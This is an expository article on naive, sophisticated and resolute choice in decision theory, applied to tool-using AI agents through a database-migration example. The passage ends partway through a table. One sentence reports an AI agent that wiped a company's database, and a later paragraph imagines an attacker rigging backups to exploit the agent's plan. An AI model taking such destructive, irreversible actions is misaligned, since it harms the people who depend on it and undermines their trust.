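# Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice for AI agents whose beliefs change during a plan

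## Plans, new evidence and three ways to follow a plan

Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that deals with choices spread out over time. An agent makes a plan, acts on the first part of it, learns something, and has to act again. By then the plan may no longer look best, and economists and philosophers have three general answers to how much it should still count. A naive agent gives the old plan no weight and solves the problem afresh at every step. A sophisticated agent also leaves each later step to its later judgement, but predicts that judgement and plans around it. A resolute agent carries out the plan it first chose.

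The question was first asked about people, such as a saver who plans to put money aside but spends it each month. It now also arises for language-model agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. Nearly every step gives the agent information it lacked when it planned.

### Ulysses and the sirens

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices and chance events in a problem, in the order they occur. The branches from a choice point are the acts open to the agent, the branches from a chance point are events outside its control, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan, or policy, is a rule that fixes what to do at every choice point the agent foresees, including after each possible observation. The steps "run the test, then migrate the database" become a plan only when they also cover what to do if the test fails.

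The usual first example is Ulysses, who has to sail past an island where sirens sing so sweetly that sailors never want to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) draws his problem as a tree with two choice points and three outcomes. He first chooses whether to have his crew tie him to the mast. If they do, he has no further choice to make and gets home to Ithaca with some humiliation. If he sails unbound, he chooses again when he hears the song. He can stay on the island for good, or sail on and reach home with his dignity intact. Before the voyage, he ranks home with dignity first, home with humiliation second and the island last. He also knows that once he hears the song, he will want to stay.

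A naive Ulysses treats every path through the tree as open to him. He likes "sail unbound, then go home" best, so he gives the crew no order, hears the song, and stays on the island. That is the outcome he ranked worst of the three when he set out.

A sophisticated Ulysses uses backward induction, solving the tree from its last choices to its first. He sees that he would choose to stay at the second choice point, so he rules out "sail unbound, then go home". That leaves the mast or the island, and he chooses the mast. Homer's Ulysses does the same in *The Odyssey*. When the singing starts, he signals to the crew to untie him, and two of them bind him with more rope. Having himself tied up is an example of precommitment, an act that removes or penalizes later options so that the agent keeps to an earlier plan.

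A resolute Ulysses picks the plan he likes best, sails unbound, and then goes home in spite of the song. If he can do this, he does better than the other two. According to the encyclopedia entry, resolute choice was never meant for him, because the song changes what he wants. Defenders of resolute choice, chiefly the philosopher Edward McClennen, mostly had in mind agents whose wants stay the same but whose attitude to risk causes them problems. In the plain version of resolute choice, the agent follows its earliest evaluation. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, uses a looser version, in which an agent is resolute if it sticks to a strategy that is a compromise between its preferences at different times.

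### A plan that survives its evidence

Ulysses learns nothing about the world from the song. In the next example, the agent does learn something. An AI agent may migrate a company's database, which involves erasing the old copy and rebuilding everything from a backup. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported an accident of this kind that took nine seconds. Migrating is worth 10 if the backup is sound and −40 if it is not, and stopping is worth 0.

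These numbers are utilities, which are defined by the gambles an agent would accept. An agent with this scale is indifferent between stopping and a migration with an 80 per cent chance of success, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built utility scales from such indifferences in 1944. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under the orthodox theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. If the backup is sound with probability 0.9, migrating at once has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, which is higher than the 0 for stopping.

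Now let the agent run a test first, without changing the value of any outcome. A sound backup passes with probability 0.95 and an unsound one with probability 0.2. The standard rule for updating on the result is conditionalization, which sets the new probability of each claim to its old probability given the evidence. The chance that the backup is sound and passes is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the chance that it is unsound and passes is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. So the test passes with probability 0.875, and after a pass the backup is sound with probability 0.855 / 0.875, or about 0.977. The test fails with probability 0.125, and after a failure the backup is sound with probability (0.9 × 0.05) / 0.125 = 0.36. The break-even point was 0.8, so the agent should go ahead after a pass and stop after a failure.

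There are four plans for what to do after the test, and they can be valued from either end of the tree.

| Plan | Value after a pass | Value after a failure | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate only if the test passes | 8.86 | 0 | 7.75 |
| Migrate whatever the result | 8.86 | −22 | 5 |
| Stop whatever the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Migrate only if the test fails | 0 | −22 | −2.75 |

Before the test, the plan "migrate only if the test passes" has an expected value of 0.855 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 7.75, compared with 5 for migrating untested. After either result, following the plan still looks best to the agent, so naive, sophisticated and resolute agents behave identically. A naive agent that has forgotten the plan will work out the same act again. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will follow the plan, so it has no need to guard against abandoning it. A resolute agent never has to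 act against its current judgement.

### Why the three agree, and on what conditions

The agreement comes from a fact about averages. For any plan,

value in advance = P(pass) × value after a pass + P(fail) × value after a failure.

For the best plan, this sum is 0.875 × 8.857 + 0.125 × 0 = 7.75. If some other act were better after a pass, switching to it and leaving the failure branch alone would raise the average, so the original plan would not have been the best one in advance. The best plan therefore stays best after every result that had some chance of occurring, though the agent also needs a fixed way to break ties between acts. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, writes out the general form of this sum and likewise concludes that agents that maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule are dynamically consistent. This means that the plan they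 judge best in advance still seems best to them at each later point it reaches. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) quotes McClennen's phrase for this property, "consistency between planned choice and actual choice".

An agent that faces ten yes-or-no results in a row, with two possible acts after each, has more than 10^600 plans to compare. If the best plan stays best and the agent can judge each later part of the tree separately, backward induction finds that plan with about two thousand comparisons, each between two acts.

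The argument assumes four things besides expected utility. The agent's goals must be stable, since otherwise the later values would use different utilities from the earlier one. The agent must conditionalize on new evidence. It must have foreseen the whole tree, so that the branches cover everything that can happen. And nobody may predict the plan and react to it, because the probabilities must not depend on which plan the agent adopts.

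Conditionalization is easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent sees the test fail and lowers its confidence in the backup only to 0.85, when it should have lowered it to 0.36. Since 0.85 is above the break-even point, the agent migrates, even though its plan not to was right. Brian Skyrms showed that a sophisticated agent that plans to learn by some other rule will, in certain specially built trees, choose a strategy that is sure to leave it worse off than another it could have had. Peter Hammond showed that, among sophisticated agents, only those who maximize expected utility and conditionalize can set out on the best-looking path in every tree and expect to finish it. According to *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026), which credits the point to Paolo Ghirardato, conditioning is the only dynamically consistent way to update.

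A dynamically consistent agent can still have a bad plan. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when one can describe it as a Bayesian with some view of how its signals arise. That view may be false. Suppose the test passes unsound backups nine times in ten, far more often than the agent believes. "Migrate only if the test passes" is then worth 8.55 − 3.6 = 4.95, slightly less than migrating without a test. The agent will notice no conflict between its plan and its later judgement, because both rest on the same mistaken view of the test. Naive, sophisticated and resolute versions of the agent will therefore make the same wrong choice.

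### A plan that does not survive

Many people, and some theories of rational choice, do not weigh risks as expected utility requires. One such theory, Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, is convenient to calculate with. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus, for each step up to a better outcome, the size of the step multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function expressing the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example is an agent called Rhoda with r(p) = p², for whom an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of that improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes such people as risk-avoidant, meaning that the less likely a benefit is, the less weight they give it relative to its probability.

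Rhoda faces the following decision tree, adapted from a pair of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. With probability 0.89 she receives $1 million and has no choice to make. With probability 0.11 she reaches a choice point, where she can take $1 million for sure or a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Her utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

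In advance, the plan of taking the sure million yields $1 million whatever happens, so its value is 1. The plan of gambling leaves her with nothing with probability 0.01, $1 million with probability 0.89 and $5 million with probability 0.10. She gets at least a million with probability 0.99 and five million with probability 0.10, so the value is

0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.

The safe plan wins, narrowly. Now suppose she reaches the choice point. The sure million is still worth 1, but the gamble is worth

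(10/11)² × 2 = 1.653,

and it wins easily.

The difference is that the branch with probability 0.89 is now closed. Rhoda's tastes are the same, and she has updated her beliefs correctly. While the branch was open, the extra four million had a probability of 0.1, which she weights at 0.01, and giving up certainty to pursue it lowered the value by 0.0199. Once the branch is closed, the extra four million has a probability of 10/11 and a weight of 0.826, and giving up certainty lowers the value by 0.174. The rule about averages also fails. If she gambles, her later values average 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 1.653 = 1.072, but the plan was worth 0.9901 to her in advance.

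An agent that maximizes expected utility cannot be caught like this, because its preference does not switch between planning and choosing. With the same utilities, it prefers the gamble both times, with expected utilities of 1.09 to 1 in advance and 1.818 to 1 at the choice point. If it assigned $5 million a utility below 1.1, it would take the sure million both times.

If Rhoda is naive, she expects to take the sure million but then gambles. If she is sophisticated, she also gambles, but she expects to. Her foresight doesn't help in this tree, because she has no earlier chance to act on it. If someone offered in advance to withdraw the gamble, she would give up as much as 0.0099 of utility to accept. If she is resolute, she takes the million, although at that moment her own formula ranks the gamble higher.

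Resolute Rhoda's choice depends on a branch that can no longer happen. If she had been offered the same two options with no earlier plan or choices behind them, she would have gambled. She therefore violates separability, the requirement that a choice depend only on what can still happen. Jaffray thinks that anyone who keeps to their plans without maximizing expected utility has to accept this violation. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of resolute choice is about how serious it is.

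### Where conflicts come from

Unknown probabilities can lead an agent to abandon its plan, just as an aversion to risk can. Jaffray's example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red, whose chance they know, than on black, a preference known as ambiguity aversion. Before the draw, someone tosses a fair coin. The plan "bet on black if heads, on yellow if tails" has a known chance of winning, exactly one third, because the black and yellow balls always total 60. With a small bonus for following the plan, an ambiguity-averse agent prefers it to betting on red. But if the coin lands heads, the plan becomes a bet on black, with an unknown chance, and the agent switches back to red. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) notes that models of ambiguity typically violate dynamic consistency, and that agents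 who judge an act by its worst expected value over a set of probabilities can avoid this only under restrictions on that set and on what they may learn. Agents who try to minimize their greatest possible regret have a similar problem. In *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), such an agent plans to open boxes until it finds a prize or runs out of them, but after the first box it prefers to stop earlier than planned.

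Ulysses' problem is that his tastes change, and everyone has a milder form of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes experiments in which people and other animals prefer a large late reward to a small early one while both are distant, but switch to the small one as it gets close. The database agent would go wrong in the same way if, partway through the job, it began to value a finished migration at 80 instead of 10. After a failed test it would still give the backup a 0.36 chance of being sound, but the expected value of going ahead would be 0.36 × 80 − 0.64 × 40 = 3.2, so it would go ahead.

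A plan can also fail without any change of mind when the agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning that it neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. The philosopher John Broome's example is Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac cannot be weighed against each other, Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain and, at its foot, just as reasonably turn back. But setting out and turning back is definitely worse than staying at home, because by then he has damaged his son's trust. He never preferred to drop the plan, but he also had no preference for continuing it. Preferences that run in a circle are worse still, because they expose the agent to a money pump, a series of offers that are each acceptable when made but together leave it worse off for certain.

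Evidence can also be unforeseen, meaning that the plan had no branch for it. While the test is running, the database agent might discover that the backup contains another company's records, which is neither a pass nor a failure. A resolute agent then has no instruction to carry out, and a sophisticated agent could not have predicted its own response to something it had never thought of. Decision theorists call this unawareness, and they distinguish agents that suspect a gap in their decision tree from agents that don't. Only an agent that suspects a gap can allow for surprises when it makes the plan.

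Finally, other agents may react to the plan. Suppose an attacker learns that the database agent migrates whenever the test passes, and tampers with every unsound backup so that it passes. The 0.2 probability of a false pass held only while nobody was exploiting the plan. It now rises to 1, and the plan's value falls from 7.75 to 8.55 − 4 = 4.55, which is less than the value of migrating without a test.

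## Naive choice: solving the problem again at every step

At each choice point, a naive agent ranks the plans still open to it by its present beliefs and preferences, and takes the first step of the best one. At the next choice point it drops the rest of that plan and does the same again. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, describe this procedure for a gambler deciding when to stop. At every time t and level of winnings x, she finds the complete plan with the highest value as seen from (t, x), but carries out only the part that applies at (t, x). Her behaviour therefore consists of the first steps of many plans, and as a whole it may match none of them.

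This gambler weighs risks according to cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose and gives unlikely extreme outcomes more weight than their probabilities. When she enters the casino, she may plan to keep playing while she is ahead and to leave if she falls behind. Once she is playing, she may instead leave when she is ahead and keep playing when she is behind, even though she always follows the plan that she currently judges best.

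### Re-solving and wrong self-prediction

The word "naive" covers two habits of this gambler. She solves the problem again at each step, and she wrongly expects to follow the plans she makes. An agent can have the first habit without the second.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a program that can model either a naive or a sophisticated agent. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the agent's impatience. The program values an action by adding its reward to the expected value of what the agent will do afterwards, so it must predict the agent's later choices. The naive agent expects to choose at a later point as if the rewards there were still d steps away. The sophisticated agent expects to choose with the delay set to zero, which is how both agents actually choose when they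 get there.

Alice, a naive agent in this program, sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which takes her past a doughnut shop. She prefers the cafe from a distance, but when she gets close to the shop she prefers the doughnuts and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but correctly forecasts that her preference would change near the shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

If k = 0, then 1/(1 + kd) is 1 at every delay, and the two forecasts are the same. The agent still works out each choice afresh when the time comes, but it makes the choice it expected to make.

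An agent that wrongly predicts its own choices also misleads anyone who tries to learn its preferences by watching it. Evans and his colleagues studied an agent that went to the doughnut shop on two trips out of three. A program that attributed all deviations from the best plan to random error inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Their own program, which allowed for time inconsistency, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe.

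An agent can unlearn the second habit through experience. Hu and Zhou let a naive agent use its observed behavior in each run as its forecast for the next. In a problem with T periods, the agent becomes sophisticated after at most T − 1 runs, because each run corrects the forecast at least one step further back from the end. Agents that distorted probabilities more needed more runs.

### Strotz on changing tastes

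In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will keep to it when they get no new information and everything turns out as expected. He concluded that they generally will not. Laibson, a later economist, credits him with the first formal theory of commitment in economics.

Strotz's person has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period. They value a consumption plan by multiplying the utility at each date by a weight that depends on how far away the date is, then adding up the results. The weight on a given date therefore changes each day as the date gets closer. Strotz distinguishes this from caring about the date itself. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason stays the same as the day approaches.

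The best plan on day 0 divides the stock so that one more unit of consumption has the same weighted value on every date. When the person solves the problem again later, the remaining dates are closer, so their weights have changed. Strotz proved that the person will keep choosing the original plan every time only if the weight on a date t days away is k^t for some constant k. How the person divides consumption between two dates depends on the ratio of their weights, and with k^t the ratio between one day and the next is always k, however near the two days are. Strotz called this the harmony case and saw no reason to think that people are born discounting this way.

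A simple departure from harmony is to count immediate rewards in full and halve all later ones. Suppose an agent with these weights can choose a reward of 60 on day 9 or 100 on day 10.

| Judged on | 60 on day 9 | 100 on day 10 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 30 | 50 | Wait for the 100 |
| Day 8 | 30 | 50 | Wait for the 100 |
| Day 9 | 60 | 50 | Take the 60 |

Economists call this pattern present bias. An agent that discounts by a constant factor k each day cannot show it. On day 0 it compares 60k^9 with 100k^10, and on day 9 it compares 60 with 100k. On both days it prefers to wait if k is above 0.6, so its preference doesn't switch.

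The naive agent plans to wait and then takes the 60. If someone had offered on day 0 to lock in the later reward for a small fee, the agent would have refused, because it expected to wait anyway. Strotz used the word "spendthrift" for people who do not foresee this conflict. In his view, though, the person on day 9 is not making a mistake, because that person has new weights and would be irrational to follow a plan only because it used to look best.

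Putting off a cost can do more harm than giving in to a tempting reward. Collins's *Sophisticated present bias* describes someone who counts all later costs at half their value and owes a library fine of $10 today, $15 next week or $25 in two weeks. Today, paying $15 next week feels like paying $7.50, so they put it off. A week later, paying $15 now feels worse than paying $25 the following week, which feels like $12.50, so they put it off again and pay $25. In *Doing It Now or Later*, Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999) analysed people who must do something exactly once. Naive people put it off if the cost is immediate, and do it too soon if the reward is immediate. When the costs are immediate, even a small present bias can severely harm naive people, but not sophisticated ones.

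### Money pumps

Present bias takes effect as time passes, but an exploiter can also get a naive agent with cyclic preferences to pay for nothing, even if those preferences never change. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a dollar for each improvement. He starts with computer C and $100. He pays a dollar to switch to B, another to switch to A and a third to switch back to C, which leaves him with his original computer and $97.

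Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) reserves "naive" for agents that rank whole plans and calls an agent myopic if it treats each offer as the only choice it will ever make. Ranking whole plans does not protect Alex from losing money. His plans end with C and $100, B and $99, A and $98, or C and $97, and each is worse than at least one of the others. One rule for such cases rejects a plan only if a second plan beats it and also beats everything it beats. The rule rejects C with $97, because C with $100 meets both conditions, but it allows Alex to aim for A with $98. Once he has A, he can no longer get C with $100. He prefers C with $97 to A with $98, the only other option left, so he pays $1 to trade A for C.

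The same thing can happen without an exploiter. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1000, where each setting gives a slightly stronger electric current. Every week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so moving up once more and then stopping always looks better than stopping now. If he decides afresh each week, he ends up in agony with $10 million, and would rather have stayed at 0.

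Gustafsson's more important pump is for agents whose preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory but don't run in a circle. According to this axiom, if an agent prefers one prospect to another, mixing both with the same chance of a third should not reverse the preference. Rhoda, with her $1 million tree, violates it. So does someone who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option.

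Suppose this person holds a ticket with two stages. They have a 2/3 chance of reaching the second stage, where they have a 1/2 chance of winning $3 million, so their overall chance of winning is 1/3. Before the first stage, an exploiter offers to exchange the ticket for an identical one that costs a dollar whatever happens. If they decline and reach the second stage, the exploiter will offer them a sure $1 million in place of the 1/2 chance of $3 million. They know all this in advance and predict that they would accept the million, so declining the first offer would effectively give them a 2/3 chance of $1 million. They prefer a 1/3 chance of $3 million minus a dollar, so they pay the dollar. They could have kept the original ticket for free by refusing both offers.

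To conclude that the preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs six premises.

1. An agent that prefers one prospect to another would give up some small amount to get it. This is why the person will pay a dollar.
2. A rational agent uses backward induction, at least at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally.
3. Separability holds, so the second-stage choice depends only on the prospects still available there.
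4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
5. The sequence of offers is possible.
6. If having certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere, however unlikely the situation is.

A resolute agent rejects separability. It plans to refuse both offers and keeps the ticket because of that plan, though it would take the million if it faced the second-stage choice in isolation. A sophisticated agent accepts all six premises and pays. Gustafsson objects to the resolute agent that it is irrational to act against one's own preference at the moment of choice.

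A naive agent does not use backward induction, so it escapes this pump. It declines the first offer, planning to decline the second, and then takes the million if it gets the chance. It has no guaranteed loss, although it ends up with the prospect it liked less.

An exploiter can take money from a naive agent that starts with the other ticket, a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The exploiter first offers to swap it for the one-in-three chance of $3 million, for a dollar. The agent pays, intending to keep the new ticket. If it reaches the second stage, the exploiter offers to swap what is now an even chance of $3 million for a sure $1 million, for another dollar, and the agent pays again. It ends up with $1 million minus two dollars if it reaches the second stage, and loses one dollar if it doesn't. It would have been better off in either case if it had refused both offers. The agent accepts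 both even if it knows about them from the start, because it ranks plans without considering which of them it will carry out.

### Abraham on the mountain

Incomplete preferences can also lead a naive agent to a worse result. In Broome's *Are intentions reasons?* (2001), Abraham prefers staying at home to turning back at the foot of the mountain, but he can't rank either against sacrificing his son.

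The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show how being unable to rank two options differs from a tie. Kay can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. A seventh day would improve the holiday, but she still couldn't rank it against the course. If the two options had been equally good, the extra day would have made the holiday better than the course.

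At home, Abraham rules out the plan to set out and turn back halfway, because staying at home is better. No option is better than the sacrifice, so he may choose it and set out. At the foot of the mountain he solves the problem again. He can no longer choose to stay at home, and no remaining option is better than turning back, so he may turn back and end up carrying out the one plan he had ruled out.

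The more often an agent reconsiders, the more likely it is to abandon a plan partway. Suppose Abraham tosses a coin whenever he can't rank his options. Once he has set out, he turns back with probability 1/2 if he has one chance to do so, and with probability 31/32 if he has five. A software agent that can't rank two program designs could waste work in the same way, by starting on one and switching to the other halfway.

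Gustafsson describes a money pump with this structure, in which an agent that can't rank an apple against an orange trades its apple for the orange, then pays a small fee to trade the orange back for the same apple. He concedes that this is a poor scheme for an exploiter, since the agent may just as reasonably keep the orange, but he still considers making both trades irrational. Some rules for dynamic choice avoid the loss by having the agent consider the options it has already passed up.

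### The case for re-solving

Re-solving does no harm under the conditions that make the three approaches agree, because it returns the plan the agent already had. It also need not add much computation. In the earlier example of ten yes-or-no results, backward induction took about two thousand comparisons. Each result rules out about half of the remaining tree, so re-solving after each one brings the total to about four thousand.

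A naive agent also needs only its current beliefs and goals, whereas a sophisticated agent needs an accurate model of its own later judgement, and a resolute agent has to remember its plan and be able to act on it. The naive agent uses all its newest evidence, including evidence the plan had no branch for. If the database agent finds another company's records in the backup, it can add "stop and report this" to its options and choose again.

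Even a present-biased agent is sometimes better off if it fails to predict its own later choices. In another of Collins's examples, someone who halves all later rewards must choose between a film worth 6 today, one worth 10 next week and one worth 16 in two weeks. The naive person plans to wait for the 16, which counts as 8 today, but next week it still counts as 8, so they take the 10. The sophisticated person foresees that they would take the 10 next week. It counts as only 5 today, so they take the 6.

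Most replanning software solves the problem again at each step without mispredicting its own later choices. A satellite navigation system plans a whole route, directs the driver through the next turn, and recalculates when the car moves or a traffic report comes in. It gives a minute of driving the same weight whether that minute is now or an hour away, so if it receives no new information, it will recommend the later turns as it first planned them. Evans and his colleagues note that a fully informed agent with no time inconsistency is the standard assumption in Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model for planning a sequence of actions. Discounting at a constant rate would not make the system depart from its plan, because this is Strotz's harmony case.

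A designer can introduce the second kind of naivety by accident. Hu and Zhou point out that an agent is time-inconsistent if it values a high average result but penalizes variance, as a cautious trading program might. The variance of a whole plan is not the average of the variances on its branches, so a plan that looks best at the start may not look best halfway through. A limited planning horizon can have a similar effect. A planner that looks only nine days ahead ignores the 100 on day 10 when it plans on day 0, but gives it full weight on day 1. It may therefore spend day 0 preparing to collect the 60 and switch to pursuing the 100 on day 1, although nothing in the world has changed.

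## Sophisticated choice: planning around one's later decisions

A naive agent makes plans that it will not follow. Strotz described two remedies for people who notice this about themselves. They can precommit, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Or they can treat their future choices as a constraint, like a budget, by ruling out every plan they would later abandon and choosing the best of the rest. Strotz called this second remedy consistent planning, and Peter Hammond later renamed it sophisticated choice.

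### Solving the tree from its end

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells Hammond's 1976 example of a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Their first choice is to take it while it is harmless and then stop, their second is never to start, and their last is to become addicted. But once they have started, they will prefer to continue. A naive person starts and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated person sees that they would not follow a plan to start and then stop, and so refuses the drug.

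Backward induction extends this reasoning to trees of any length.

1. Find the choice points that have no further choices after them. At each one, work out what the agent will choose, using the beliefs and preferences it will have there.
2. Delete the other acts at those points.
3. Go back to the choice points just before them. Work out what the agent will choose there, taking everything later as settled.
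4. Repeat until the start of the tree.

Each comparison uses the preferences the agent will have when it makes that choice. The agent will carry out the resulting plan, but it may have preferred a different one if it could settle every choice in the decision tree at the start.

Economists often describe sophisticated choice as a game between several players who are all the same person. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra gave every choice point its own player, with the preferences the person has at that point. Backward induction then finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its own choice, even at points the game never reaches. On this view, as Buchak explains, I can influence my later self only in the ways I can influence other people. I can offer it rewards, remove options or try to change what it cares about, but I can't make its choice.

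Sophisticated and naive agents sometimes make the same choices. Suppose someone has 100 units to consume over three periods, gets utility equal to the logarithm of what they consume in each, and in every period counts all later utility at half its value. In the first period, a naive person consumes 50 and plans to consume 25 in each of the others. In the second period, they consume about 33, leaving 17. A sophisticated person foresees this but still consumes 50 at the start, because with logarithmic utility, how the remainder will be split does not affect how much to save. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) credit this result to Robert Pollak and find other kinds of preferences for which naive and sophisticated choice agree.

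### The price of binding in the $1 million tree

Rhoda gives a chance p of doing better a weight of only p². In the $1 million tree, she has a 0.11 chance of reaching the choice point, and she foresees that she will gamble if she gets there. In advance, she values gambling at 0.9901 and taking the sure million at 1, so she will give up as much as 0.0099 of utility in every outcome to bind herself to taking the million.

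At the choice point, however, the gamble is worth 1.653, so she would give up as much as 0.653 to be released, about 66 times the most she would have given up to be bound. If she expects someone to offer to release her for 0.5, she also expects to accept, so she will give up nothing to be bound. A penalty of more than 0.653 for gambling would work as well as removing the gamble, because she would take the million and never incur the penalty.

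Her conflict depends on the probability q that she reaches the choice point. Binding is worth 2q/11 − 101q²/121 to her. This value peaks when q is close to 0.11 and falls to zero when q is about 0.22. Above that, she prefers the gamble in advance too, so she has no reason to bind herself.

### Hammond's argument for expected utility

An agent that maximizes expected utility and keeps the same goals would pay nothing to bind itself in this tree. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, goes further and argues that rational behaviour in decision trees has to maximize expected utility. He places three requirements on any rule that prescribes behaviour in decision trees of every shape, including trees with chance events of unknown probability.

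- **Consistency in subtrees.** The rule prescribes the same behaviour in the rest of a tree as it would if the rest were the whole problem.
- **Consequentialism.** The consequences the agent ends up choosing depend only on which consequences are available, and not on how the tree arranges them.
- **Continuity.** No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble that might lead to it, however small the risk.

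Consistency and consequentialism imply that the agent's choices reveal a ranking that has no cycles and satisfies independence. Adding continuity implies that the agent maximizes expected utility.

The ranking cannot contain a cycle, as the example of Alex shows. He prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose he would choose A if he could have any of the three for free. Now suppose he must first decide whether to take B and, if he doesn't, choose between A and C. At the second point he would take C, as he would if that were the whole problem. He can therefore no longer end up with A, even though the same three computers are available in both decision trees. If he would have chosen B or C from the three, a similar tree would prevent him from ending up with that computer.

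Independence follows if an agent makes the same choice before a chance event as after it. Howard Raiffa had already made this point in 1968 with an urn of 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize, and a white ball gives a choice between a sure $1 million and Rhoda's gamble. Raiffa asked whether someone who has drawn a white ball should care what the orange prize was, and whether they should choose differently if they had to announce their choice five minutes before the draw. Anyone who answers no to both must make the same choice whether the orange prize is $1 million or nothing. When Rhoda chooses in advance, she takes the sure million in the first case and the gamble in the second, as many people would.

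Critics mostly accept Hammond's mathematics but reject a premise. Edward McClennen divided Hammond's consequentialism into several conditions, and Lotito uses them to show what each approach gives up when preferences violate independence. A naive agent gives up dynamic consistency. A resolute agent gives up separability, because the orange prize still affects its choice after the draw. A sophisticated agent keeps both, but it no longer treats a plan it must carry out step by step as equivalent to the same plan executed by a machine. Rhoda would set such a machine to take the million, but without one she gambles. Her behaviour therefore depends on the structure of the decision tree, so foresight alone does not satisfy Hammond's premises.

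The economist Mark Machina attacked separability with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, she does not want to toss again, although she has the same options as before. One reply is that the outcomes have changed, because "the child gets the treat after a fair toss" is different from "the child gets the treat". Verbeek's *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* examines whether redescribing outcomes like this can save both consequentialism and expected utility. But if every such description is allowed, the theory no longer rules anything out, since Rhoda could equally describe one outcome as "nothing, after turning down a sure million". Hammond's theorem shows that an agent with Rhoda's preferences must be sensitive to the order of events or to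 what might have happened, but it can't establish whether that sensitivity is a mistake.

### Procrastinators with and without foresight

Foresight can help a great deal when the problem is present bias. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) adapts two examples from Rabin and O'Donoghue in which someone has to write a report. This person counts today's effort double, which is equivalent to counting all later effort at half.

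Suppose the report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday or 1.5 on Friday. On Thursday, doing it now feels like 2 and doing it tomorrow feels like 1.5, so both types of person wait. The sophisticated person correctly predicts that their bias will make the work feel like 3 on Friday, but they still wait because on Thursday it feels like only 1.5.

Now add the option of doing the report on Saturday, at 2.25. A naive person puts it off twice, like the person with the library fine, and does it on Saturday. A sophisticated person foresees on Thursday that if they wait, they will wait again on Friday and face the 2.25. Doing the report now feels like 2, so they do it at once.

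Kleinberg and colleagues proved a worst-case limit for any task that can be drawn as a network of steps with costs. If a sophisticated agent multiplies present costs by b, its total cost is never more than b times the lowest possible. The proof works back from the end of the task. Suppose the limit already holds for every later stage. The next step on the lowest-cost route feels b times as costly as it is, and the rest will cost at most b times its minimum, so this option feels at most b times as costly as the lowest possible total. The agent will choose a different step only if that option feels no worse. Since an option's real cost is never higher than it feels, the limit holds whichever step the agent chooses.

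No such limit applies to a naive agent. Suppose the effort needed to do the report starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 a day for ten days. With b = 2, doing it tomorrow always feels slightly better than doing it today, so the naive agent waits until the last day, when the report takes an effort of 613. The sophisticated agent does it on the first day, when it takes 1. If there were one more day, the sophisticated agent would do the report on the second day, when it takes 1.9.

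#### When foresight makes things worse

On other tasks, the sophisticated agent does worse. In a numerical version of a case from Kleinberg and colleagues, again with b = 2, an agent can incur a cost of 100 today and finish the job tomorrow at a cost of 1, or a day later at a cost of 1.9. Alternatively, it can incur no cost today and a cost of 201.8 later.

| | How it feels today | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
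| Pay 100 now, finish tomorrow | 201 | 101 |
| Pay 100 now, finish a day late | 201.9 | 101.9 |
| Pay nothing now | 201.8 | 201.8 |

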